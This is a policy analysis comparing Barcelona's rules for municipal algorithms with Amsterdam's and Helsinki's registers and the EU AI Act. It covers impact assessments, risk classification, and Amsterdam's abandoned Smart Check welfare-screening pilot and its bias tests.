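# Barcelona's rules for municipal algorithms compared with Amsterdam, Helsinki and the EU AI Act

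## What the three cities and the EU adopted, and how binding it is

Municipal algorithms are programs that a city government uses to make decisions or to help its staff make them. Barcelona uses them to sort residents' complaints and to suggest support for people who come to social services. During the pandemic it also used them to monitor crowding on its beaches. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, and others, usually called artificial intelligence (AI), learn patterns from data. Several European cities have set rules for such programs since 2020, and in 2024 the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which applies to cities as well as companies.

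Amsterdam and Helsinki began with disclosure. In September 2020, each opened a public register where residents can look up algorithms the city uses. Barcelona began with a policy document, published in April 2021, and in December 2022 added a procedure that its departments must follow when they want to buy or try out an algorithmic system. The EU passed a law, the AI Act. A Barcelona official therefore works under a policy, a procedure and a law, which differ greatly in how binding they are.

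### Barcelona's 2021 measure

In June 2020 Barcelona's full council unanimously approved a declaration in favour of trustworthy and ethical technology. The strategy of April 2021 was meant to put it into practice. The strategy is a "government measure" (*mesura de govern*), which the municipal government uses to set itself a programme of action. In it the city council wrote that its use of AI was still at an early stage, mostly pilots, and that it had no internal instrument to organise this work (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2021). The council also cited two failures abroad. The British government had used an algorithm to set students' grades in 2020, which lowered the marks of good students at schools with weak records, and a court in The Hague had stopped a system that singled out benefit recipients as likely fraudsters.

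The measure sets seven guiding principles for any technology the city promotes: human action and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, inclusion and equity; social and environmental commitment; and responsibility, accountability and democratic control. The list closely follows the seven requirements in the ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group issued in 2019, but Barcelona added "democratic control". Under these principles, the city promised to increase human oversight as the risk to people rises, to open the code of the algorithms it develops itself and of those it applies in public policy, and to provide quick redress for any harm.

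The most important of the twenty actions that follow are a public register of algorithms, an internal protocol, standard contract clauses and an advisory council of experts. Others include a catalogue of the systems already in use, staff training and an international observatory of urban AI.

Barcelona presented the measure to a council commission on 21 April 2021, according to Barcelona City Council's *Boosting the development of AI in municipal services* (2021). The European Commission proposed the AI Act on the same day. Barcelona's drafters knew the proposal was coming, since the measure gives its date and commits the city to revising its own rules once EU law is in place. The measure also names Amsterdam and Helsinki, along with New York, Toronto and Seattle, among the cities Barcelona was joining.

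All of this is a statement of intent, and the measure sets no consequence for missing a deadline. Barcelona City Council meant to start every action within twelve months, but the protocol took twenty months, and the council then postponed the register and the advisory body until 2023.

### The 2022 protocol and the bodies behind it

Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Definició de metodologies de treball i protocols* (2022) sets out steps for applying the principles. The city's government commission approved it on 15 December 2022, and the municipal gazette published it eight days later.

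The protocol covers a system from the first idea to its retirement. A department that wants a system files a request stating what it needs, which alternatives it considered, what data the system would use, and whom it might harm. The municipal IT institute then rates the risk, and if it is high, outside experts write an algorithmic impact study before the tender. The contract includes special terms, an outside body audits the system every year, and the department writes a closing report when the system is retired. An adapted version of the protocol applies to pilots, in which a company tests a product in the city's streets without the city buying it.

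One of the 2021 promises was to open the code of whatever the city applies in public policy. Under the protocol, however, the source code and other technical details that a supplier hands over stay confidential, and the city destroys its copy after the audit. A supplier that objects even to this can give the material directly to the auditor. The commercial reasons for this arrangement are understandable, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise.

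Several bodies share the work:

- The Technical AI Office belongs to the Institut Municipal d'Informàtica (IMI), the municipal institute that supplies most of the city's IT. It sets technical standards, develops pilots and assigns each request its risk category.
- The cross-departmental commission brings together the departments and dependent bodies that work on AI projects. It validates proposed systems and settles disputes over their use.
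- The Advisory Council on AI, Ethics and Digital Rights sits outside the administration. Barcelona City Council describes its fifteen members as independent experts with long academic careers. They write the impact studies, which the city must request for high-risk systems and is free to disregard.

There is also a "city pact" for technological humanism, a forum of companies, associations and institutions whose signatories meet once a year.

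The protocol refers to the Advisory Council as already created, but the mayoral decree that gave the council its functions dates from 16 March 2023, according to Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Estratègia per a l’adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (2026), the strategy that updates the 2021 measure. For its first three months, the protocol therefore required studies from a council that had no formal powers. The IMI's position is a more lasting weakness. It is the likely contracting body for the city's algorithmic systems, its own office rates their risk, and it leads the hiring of the auditors. The Advisory Council is the main outside check before a tender, but it writes a study only if the IMI's office has rated the system high-risk.

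The Municipal Data Office is a separate body. Barcelona City Council set it up under an earlier policy, from 2018, and put a chief data officer in charge. It is responsible for data governance, which covers the quality, management, sharing and reuse of municipal data, whether or not an algorithm uses the data. A department that needs better records to train a model would go to the Data Office, but it has to go to the IMI for a risk rating.

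### What Amsterdam and Helsinki began with

Amsterdam and Helsinki both built their registers on a platform from the company Saidot. The registers were meant to document the decisions and assumptions behind an algorithm in a standard, searchable form, so that residents and independent auditors could question them. Both cities published their registers in 2020, when there was no EU law on AI to require it.

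Amsterdam also had standard clauses for buying trustworthy AI, and the Barcelona protocol cites them as the basis for its own. Amsterdam's clauses, for example, allow a supplier to use the city's data, and any data the service generates, only to perform the contract. Barcelona's clauses were still in draft when the protocol was published.

Amsterdam's contract clauses are more binding than its register, although the register gets more attention. Officials have to write down what a system does in the register, which may embarrass them into improving it. The city can hold suppliers to the clauses they sign.

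### The AI Act's risk tiers and its two main roles

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to people. It bans a few, including social scoring and some forms of behavioural manipulation and biometric classification. High-risk systems are legal under strict conditions. They include systems that help decide who gets into a school, gets a job or receives essential public services, as well as some used in policing, migration and the courts. The next level down carries a duty of transparency. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. People may freely use everything else, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT.

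The Barcelona research centre CIDOB (2024), in a briefing on the AI Act for local governments, expects many municipal systems to carry high or limited risk, such as those used to assess applicants for social services or manage traffic. In road traffic management, the Act's high-risk category covers safety components, so a program that only forecasts congestion may well fall outside it.

Barcelona adopted the EU AI Act's risk tiers while the Act was still a proposal. Under its protocol, the city refuses any request for a system in the banned tier and applies its strictest safeguards to high-risk systems. The final classification would follow whatever law the EU enacted.

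The Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its authority in a professional capacity. The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, and a design that lets people oversee the system. A deployer must use the system as instructed and put competent people in charge of it. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems.

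A city is usually a deployer, because it buys a finished product and uses it. But if it commissions its own system and runs it under its own name, it is the provider, even if an outside firm wrote all the code. Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose.

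Barcelona can expect to be both a deployer and a provider of AI systems under the EU AI Act. The city council acquires a significant part of its AI systems from companies and research centres, and it also wants to let other administrations reuse systems designed by the city or on its behalf. Sharing those systems could give it a provider's duties towards those administrations. The city's 2022 protocol covers both ready-made and commissioned systems but does not distinguish between the two roles, so the city now has to add that distinction.

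### What happens after a breach

| Instrument | Binds | Enforcer | A resident's recourse | Fine on the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona's 2021 measure | The municipal government, politically | The council and the voters | Political pressure | None |
| Barcelona's 2022 protocol | City departments; suppliers through their contracts | The city itself | The city's complaint channels | None |
| Amsterdam's and Helsinki's registers | The city that publishes | The city itself | Reading and questioning the entries | None |
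| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, cities included | National authorities | A complaint to the authority; an explanation of some decisions | Each member state decides |

Barcelona's protocol is the most detailed of the city instruments. The City Council's English summary, *Protocol for incorporating artificial intelligence into all municipal services*, correctly describes it as internal. If an audit finds a supplier in breach and the supplier does not fix the breach in time, the city can impose the penalties in the contract, but the protocol has no penalty for a department that skips a step.

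A resident might not get far in court either. Under Spain's Law 40/2015 on the public sector, a breach of an internal instruction does not by itself invalidate an administrative act, though it can lead to disciplinary action. The 2021 measure announced the protocol as an instruction of this kind. If the courts agree, nobody could have a decision overturned merely because the department never asked for an impact study. A resident would have to rely on other law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. The city is considering a catalogue of digital rights, possibly inside an ordinance, that could include a right to challenge decisions made by AI. Including that right in an ordinance would change residents' legal position, because an ordinance applies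 beyond the administration's own staff.

Once the relevant parts apply, the AI Act gives residents more rights, and cities cannot opt out of them. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful.

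Article 99 lets each member state decide to what extent it will fine its own public bodies, and Spain seems unlikely to fine them. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced on 26 May that the cabinet had approved a bill adapting Spanish law to the Act. According to Digital Watch's *Spain approves draft law adapting the EU AI Act into national legislation*, the bill makes the Spanish AI supervisory agency in A Coruña the central authority, while the data protection agency and others handle their own fields. For public administrations, it provides only warnings and internal disciplinary measures, according to *IT and data*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The lower house sent the text to its economy committee and took amendments until 30 June, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*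 (2026). In August, the documentation service of the Congreso de los Diputados was still treating it as a bill.

If the bill passes in that form, a company that provides a defective high-risk system would risk a heavy fine, while Barcelona would get a warning for providing the same system. The bill would also create an inventory of AI systems used in administrative procedures, but it would cover only the state public sector, not city systems.

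Whether Amsterdam and Helsinki can be fined under the AI Act depends on Dutch and Finnish law. Data protection law is a rough precedent, because it also lets member states decide whether to fine public bodies. Spain and Finland exempt their public authorities from data protection fines, while the Dutch regulator has fined the national tax administration. If the three countries treat AI the same way, Amsterdam will be the only one of the three cities that can be fined.

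## Deciding which systems are covered and assessing their effects

Barcelona's procedure opens with a request form, on which a department must describe its need and justify its choice of an algorithm. The department then sets out the system's scope, rules of use and timetable, and how it would handle any errors, biases or harms it can foresee. It must also define how outside experts will get access to the system after launch, though the model form that Ajuntament de Barcelona published with the protocol has no field for this.

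The Technical AI Office then has two weeks to write a report that expands on the department's information, examines the risks and proposes ways to reduce them, including talks with the communities affected. If the office rates the risk unacceptable, the procedure ends. If it rates the risk high, it informs the cross-departmental commission and asks the Advisory Council for an algorithmic impact study, which the council's experts write for a fee within three weeks. If it rates the risk limited or minimal, the department can start drafting the tender documents.

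The city limited the study to three weeks so that it would not slow down procurement. That is a short time for the experts to describe the system and its context, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, work through the ethical trade-offs, assess its effect on fundamental rights, and recommend changes.

The design comes from a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, an American research centre. One aim Barcelona took from it is to let residents respond to a planned system and contest its use, but the procedure has no public comment period before the tender. The city publishes a study only if the project goes to tender, so if a department drops its plan because of a study, that study remains unpublished.

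After receiving the study, the department that requested the system decides whether to continue and which recommendations to include in the tender. This is a weak check, although a department might hesitate to ignore a critical study that the public will be able to read. The check is even weaker for pilots, because the Advisory Council's opinion is optional when a high-risk system is being piloted.

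### Which algorithms the protocol reaches

The protocol seems to contradict itself about its scope. The introduction applies it to any algorithmic system that the city promotes, but a few pages later the protocol says it is not one of general application. It says the city will apply it systematically to high-risk systems, and that the city's AI governance bodies may extend it to others.

The labels on the individual steps mostly resolve this, because they list the risk levels at which each step is mandatory. The request form, the risk report and the data protection check are mandatory at every level, while the impact study is mandatory only for high-risk systems. The rules are therefore best read as requiring every system to enter the procedure, but only high-risk systems to go through all of it. If entry were optional, a department could decide that its own system was harmless and never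 ask for a rating.

The drafters define systems that the city "promotes" as those it puts out to tender or tests in its pilot programme, which seems to leave out tools that municipal staff build themselves. The procedure also begins with a new request, so it has no way to bring in tools already in use in December 2022.

The protocol defines an algorithm very broadly, from regression models and decision trees to neural networks. But the form also has each department write its own definition of an "automated decision-making system", so two departments could define it differently. A department that does not think its tool counts will not file a form, and the protocol does not assign anyone to look for undeclared tools.

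### The Act's test for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, an official has to establish whether the system is AI, whether its use is on the high-risk list, and whether an exemption applies.

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Most of the difficult cases depend on the meaning of "infers". According to the Act's recitals, the definition does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it is narrower than Barcelona's. For example, a program that ranks applications using a fixed points table is an algorithm under Barcelona's protocol but probably not AI under the Act.

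Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The entry that matters most to a city's social services covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also includes systems used to evaluate staff and to rank emergency calls.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do one of the following:

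- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons, so a city that buys a product will usually start from its supplier's assessment.

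The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, the trade association Leaseurope reported. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, expected the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which is one of the high-risk duties, to move to December 2027 as well. Officials who know the 2024 wording of Articles 3, 6 and 27 can check it against Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows additions to the Act in green and deletions in red.

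### The two assessments compared

| | Barcelona's algorithmic impact study | The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Those that the Technical AI Office rates high-risk | Annex III systems that public bodies use, except in critical infrastructure |
| Author | Outside experts on the Advisory Council | The deployer, usually the city itself |
| Timing | Before the tender, within three weeks | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
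| Content | Purpose and context; necessity and proportionality; ethical trade-offs; effects on rights; human oversight; risks and remedies; recommendations | How, how long and how often the city will use the system; who is affected; specific harms; human oversight; what happens if harm occurs, including complaints |
| Readers | The department; the public, if the project goes to tender | The market surveillance authority; the public, through a summary in the EU database |
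| Power to stop the project | None: the department decides | None: the city notifies the authority but needs no approval |

Barcelona's experts write their study when there may be no product yet. They can ask whether the city should have the system at all, but they often cannot test how accurate or biased it is. Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies later, once the product exists. It requires the city to describe how its staff will use the system, but not to show that the city needs it.

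Barcelona therefore cannot simply file its impact study as the Article 27 assessment. In its 2026 strategy, Ajuntament de Barcelona accepts that the protocol still needs a procedure for that assessment. The city could also ask the Advisory Council to draft it, so that the people who want a system are not the only ones assessing it. The Act makes the deployer responsible for the assessment but does not prevent it from using outside experts.

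Amsterdam and Helsinki will have the same duty under Article 27, whatever their own rules require.

### An example: Barcelona's social services algorithm

The 2026 strategy describes an algorithm trained on about 200,000 social services interviews. It identifies the problems in each case and suggests specific resources to deal with them. The city also compares the algorithm's output with the decisions of its professionals. The strategy doesn't give the algorithm a risk classification, so any classification here is an analysis of these few facts, not an official finding.

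Suppose the social services department proposed this system today. On the request form, it would name the interviews as its data and have to consider whom the system could harm. For example, if social workers rarely offered home help to a certain group, a model that learned from their interviews might rarely suggest it for that group. The Technical AI Office would then rate the system. If the rating was "high", the Advisory Council would have three weeks to consider, among other things, whether social workers need the suggestions and what happens when they disagree with them. The department could go ahead even if the council advised against it.

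Under the Act, the system is almost certainly AI, because it learned from examples how to produce its suggestions. Whether it is high-risk depends on what the "resources" are and how staff use the suggestions. If the resources include home care or emergency payments, and staff rely on the algorithm to decide who gets them, the system helps evaluate eligibility for essential services and belongs on the Annex III list. It is probably not on the list if it only points staff to services that are open to everyone, or if other officials decide on eligibility without seeing its output.

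If the system is on the list, the provider might argue that it is exempt under Article 6(3) because it only does preparatory work for a social worker's assessment. This argument probably fails, because the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, economic situation or behaviour. A program that identifies a person's problems from their case seems to do that. The exemption would be more plausible for a much simpler tool, such as one that puts interview notes into a standard format.

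The comparison with professionals' decisions could also make the system high-risk. The comparison adds little risk if the city uses it only to check the algorithm, but the system would come under the employment entry in Annex III if managers used the comparison to judge individual social workers' performance.

Most of these facts concern how people use the system, so an official could not learn them from the code. They can also change after the launch. Social workers who consult a list of suggestions now and then could end up following it after a year of staff shortages.

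### RVD-BCN: a police tool outside the definition

On 6 November 2024, an organisation asked Barcelona for a list of the AI tools that its municipal police, the Guàrdia Urbana, was using. It asked about tools for crime prediction, biometric identification and the analysis of text and audio, including when the police had started using each tool and who had developed it. Two weeks later, the police replied that they had no AI tools of these kinds.

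The organisation complained to the GAIP, Catalonia's transparency commission, citing public information about RVD-BCN, a tool that assesses the risk that a woman will suffer violence from her partner or former partner. On 22 January 2025, the city answered that RVD-BCN was a risk assessment tool but could not be considered AI. The commission forwarded this answer to the organisation and gave it five working days to object. The commission received no reply and closed the case on 6 February (GAIP, *Resolució 142/2025, de 6 de febrer*, 2025). It treated the information as delivered and did not rule on whether RVD-BCN is AI. The resolution mentions the city's explanation but does not reproduce it.

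The city may well be right that RVD-BCN is not AI. If staff answer set questions about a case and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score, the tool probably does not "infer" anything in the Act's sense, and the Act would not apply to it. But Annex III includes AI that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so if RVD-BCN is AI, it is likely to be a high-risk system that needs an Article 27 assessment.

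The difference matters much less to the woman being assessed, because a score that is too low could leave her without protection whether it comes from a trained model or a points table. Barcelona's protocol defines "algorithm" broadly enough to cover many tools of this kind, but the public exchange was only about "artificial intelligence". A journalist or councillor who wants a full answer should ask about algorithmic systems and risk assessment tools, and the city should answer in the same terms.

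### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check system far more than either procedure requires and still had to abandon it. The city began designing the model in 2019 to pick out the welfare applications most in need of investigation. Caseworkers were doing this screening themselves, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher proportion that uncovered errors.

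Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, studied the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the reporters the code and ran their tests on real data that it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the method and results. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures when it reran parts of the analysis, which is a weakness.

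The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check also lists a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment.

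In March 2022, the Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, but continued the experiment.

#### The bias tests

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It had to choose what "fair" would mean, and decided that each group should have the same share of applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first model:

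| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants without errors | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, but by the measure in the last row it treated Dutch applicants worse. Both results are correct. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on every measure. The 60% and 47% also depend on the judgement of investigators, who may have been biased.

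The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the stored applications, by the city's measure, but the gap between parents and people without children grew.

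Tests like these need data on characteristics such as ethnic background, whose use data protection law restricts. The 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for some processing of such data, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so other cities may find these tests easier to run.

#### The pilot

The city then tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023. An enforcement officer checked each flag, another officer investigated if necessary, and a third official made the decision. This time the bias was reversed, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

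Accounts of its performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. More than half of the training examples were labelled "worthy of investigation", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants, so the city may have set the threshold for a flag too low. That could explain the additional investigations, but not why the bias had reversed. The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to a summary on the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

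The comparison with caseworkers is unreliable in any case, because accounts of the pilot conflict. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no direct comparison, while the MIT Technology Review article says a person reviewed the same applications in parallel. The accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot for that reason in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

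Barcelona's impact study and an Article 27 assessment might both have missed the problem. Barcelona's experts would have written their study before there was a model to test. An Article 27 assessment just before the pilot could have cited the reweighted results, which looked good. The new bias appeared only when Amsterdam used the model on new applicants, which is a strong argument for a limited live trial like Amsterdam's, with human checks and a clear condition for stopping.

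The Participation Council, however, questioned whether the system was worth having. The city could have settled that in 2022, before the pilot, because the answer did not depend on any test result. Barcelona's study covers necessity and proportionality, but a department there could overrule its experts, just as Amsterdam overruled the Participation Council.

City officials drew different lessons from the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about another year to improve the model. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, thought the city had perhaps started with too complicated a system, and ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the city's return to screening by caseworkers. The city's own tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised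 a report on human bias in the welfare process but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

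## Publishing systems in a register

Amsterdam's public register still lists Smart Check, with the status "out of use". The entry names the assessments the city made before the pilot, so a resident who reads about the pilot's failure can find out what they were. A register should offer this kind of information on every system, without anyone having to ask for it.

In a joint 2020 white paper, Amsterdam and Helsinki proposed eight headings for a register entry: purpose and impacts, accountability, datasets, data processing, non-discrimination, human oversight, risks and how to reduce them, and explainability. They recommended that governments publish this information for all their algorithmic systems.

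Helsinki's entries mostly follow the proposal. Its *Parking chatbot* entry, for example, names the responsible department, a contact person and the supplier, IBM. The city trained the chatbot on sample questions from its own service experts. Under "non-discrimination", the city explains that the chatbot works in Finnish, Swedish and English but cannot correct spelling mistakes, which may be a problem for non-native speakers. Under "risk management", it admits that wrong advice could lead to a parking fine and tells drivers how to make a claim if that happens. The part on performance is less useful because it doesn't give the number of questions the chatbot answers correctly, although the city measures this.

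Amsterdam's register includes ChatAmsterdam, a generative AI assistant for municipal staff. The city writes that the chatbot makes no decisions by itself, because the employee who asks a question reads the answer before using it. This is how the city expects staff to behave, and a reader can't confirm from the register that they do. The city does not classify ChatAmsterdam as an "impactful" algorithm. It last changed the entry on 10 September 2025, whereas Helsinki's entry for its parking chatbot has no date, so a reader can't tell whether that chatbot still has trouble with spelling.

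### What the two cities list

Helsinki's register launched with four chatbots and a system that manages the city library's collection, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. Amsterdam's launched with three systems, which checked parking, sorted residents' reports about public space, and estimated the probability that a home was an illegal holiday rental. Both cities planned to add more that autumn.

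Helsinki has added little since. In September 2026, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* had nine entries. Eight were for chatbots, one of which the city no longer uses, and the ninth was for the library system.

Amsterdam's register grew much more. On 1 January 2025 the city merged it into the Dutch government's national Algorithm Register, which reduced the city's costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). On 5 June 2026, Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 69 entries for Amsterdam, 45 for Utrecht and 28 for Rotterdam, out of a national total of 1,450.

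The small size of the first registers led to an early dispute. Within a month of the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote a favourable commentary, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He conceded that eight services were not many but found the project extremely interesting. He thought the entries showed AI as ordinary digital technology that deals with matters such as parking, and that the cities could easily add more services.

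Cath and Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), drawing on their doctoral research and fieldwork in the Netherlands. They also counted eight entries across both cities, none of which concerned welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm. They argued that listing only harmless systems makes a city's use of AI look harmless in general, and they doubted that the cities would ever add the most sensitive ones. They noticed that Amsterdam had removed two entries from the register's homepage during 2021, one of which covered gait recognition to enforce social distancing during the pandemic. The reason for the removal was unclear.

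Cath and Jansen were right about the 2021 register, although their description of its entries as "largely uncontentious" was generous, since one algorithm directed inspectors towards suspected illegal rentals. Their prediction was wrong for Amsterdam. The Municipality of Amsterdam's list, as updated to 17 September 2025, has 61 entries. Besides Smart Check, they include a system that offsets other income against welfare benefits, an analysis of whether a location needs camera surveillance, and dashboards on area bans and demonstrations.

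The prediction has held up better for Helsinki, whose AI register still contains nothing on welfare decisions or enforcement. Helsinki may not use algorithms for these purposes, but the register also leaves out AI work that the city has described elsewhere. In *Miten Helsinki hyödyntää tekoälyä suunnittelussa ja rakentamisessa?*, Lehmuskoski (2026), who heads the urban environment division, presented examples that are missing from the register. The division has tried using AI to recognise buildings in aerial images, find errors in the property register and sort residents' feedback on maintenance.

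Some of these trials could affect residents. Under Finland's new building law, buildings under 30 square metres generally no longer need a permit, but they still use up part of a plot's building rights. If software misses a shed or detects one that isn't there, the city's records of what the owner may still build could be wrong.

The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* describes the register as a constantly updated window to all the AI systems the city currently uses. Helsinki could argue that trials are not yet "use", but Amsterdam lists five systems that are still in development, and residents have a better chance of influencing a system before the city has committed to it.

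Some omissions are beyond a city's control. Cath and Jansen pointed out that Amsterdam's register did not cover police facial recognition trials or the scanning cars that companies operate in the city. The Dutch and Finnish police are both national forces. Joining the national register helps somewhat, because other Dutch public bodies publish there too, but companies do not have to.

### What the entries leave out

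Amsterdam classes 32 of the 61 algorithms on that list as "impactful". For 11 of the 32, the field for impact assessments is empty. Six of these 11 are out of use, but five are not, including a program that compares faces when people register as non-residents. A reader can't tell from an empty field whether the city made an assessment. Only three of the 61 entries mention the Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms (IAMA).

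The entries look recent, since the city last changed 58 of them between 9 and 17 September 2025. So many edits in nine days suggest that staff went through the whole list at once, but the dates do not show how thoroughly they checked each system.

Registers outside Amsterdam have these gaps too. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) review the research on registers and group the criticisms into problems of scope (what a government lists), information (what each entry discloses) and effectiveness (whether registers achieve their aims). They cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that only 5% of entries in the Dutch register included a fundamental rights assessment and that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The second finding is now out of date, since at least half of the 342 municipalities on the Algorithm Register's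 dashboard had published something by June 2026.

Even when a register entry names an assessment, the assessment may be hard to get. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, studied the country's ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam. It read the register, other public documents and news reports, and requested the impact assessments under the freedom of information law. All but two municipalities missed the legal deadline for a reply, and Bits of Freedom concluded that they provide too little information about their use of algorithms. If municipalities attached assessments to their register entries, people would not have to request them.

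Soizic Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana, a Spanish civil society network, counted 34 registers in the EU in 2025. According to Peljto and colleagues, Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana recommend that public bodies explain why information is missing instead of leaving a field empty. That would be an easy improvement for Amsterdam.

What readers can learn from a register also depends on its fields. The Eurocities standard, which a group of cities developed through the Eurocities network, requires a description of the training data, separate from the data the system uses in operation. The Dutch publication standard has no separate field for training data. With one, readers of the Smart Check entry could have questioned the past investigations used to train the model. The Eurocities standard also has an optional field on bias, requires cities to explain how staff can intervene and how people can object, and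 lets cities mark a system with one of seven stages from planned to retired.

Barcelona, Rotterdam, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Bologna, Brussels and Sofia developed the Eurocities standard, and Peljto and colleagues now count nine cities involved. A city can be involved without publishing in this format. Rotterdam and Eindhoven, for example, have entries in the Dutch national register, which uses its own standard. The Eurocities standard is voluntary, and all its fields are free text, so a city can fill in a "required" field with a vague sentence.

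Register fields are of little use if nobody fills them in, as two German platforms show. Peljto and colleagues audited the federal administration's marketplace for AI applications (MaKI) and Plattform Lernende Systeme, which mainly presents AI from research and industry. They turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists and marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, unfulfilled or impossible to judge from outside. Both platforms did reasonably well on basic information. But MaKI gave a risk classification with no further detail, and its fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system examined. Plattform Lernende Systeme published nothing on risk.

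The audit is limited as evidence about cities because neither platform is a municipal register, and one is not mainly about government. The checklists also give every item equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment.

### Whether anyone reads them

There is little evidence that residents use registers. The main figures on the Dutch dashboard are counts of organisations and descriptions, not readers. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) is a qualitative study, made for the Dutch interior ministry, of how actual and potential users experience the national register. Such a study can show what confuses people, but not how many residents open the site.

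Oversight bodies and civil society watchdogs are a more plausible audience, but Dutch ones told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use to them too. She still concluded that registers intended to support outside accountability should be written for these intermediaries. A city that took this advice would publish more technical detail and worry less about making every sentence simple.

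Nieuwenhuizen also found that registration has a benefit even if nobody reads the entries, because filling one in made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights and ethics team, similarly argues in the Digital Government article that openness pushes an organisation to stay critical of its own algorithms.

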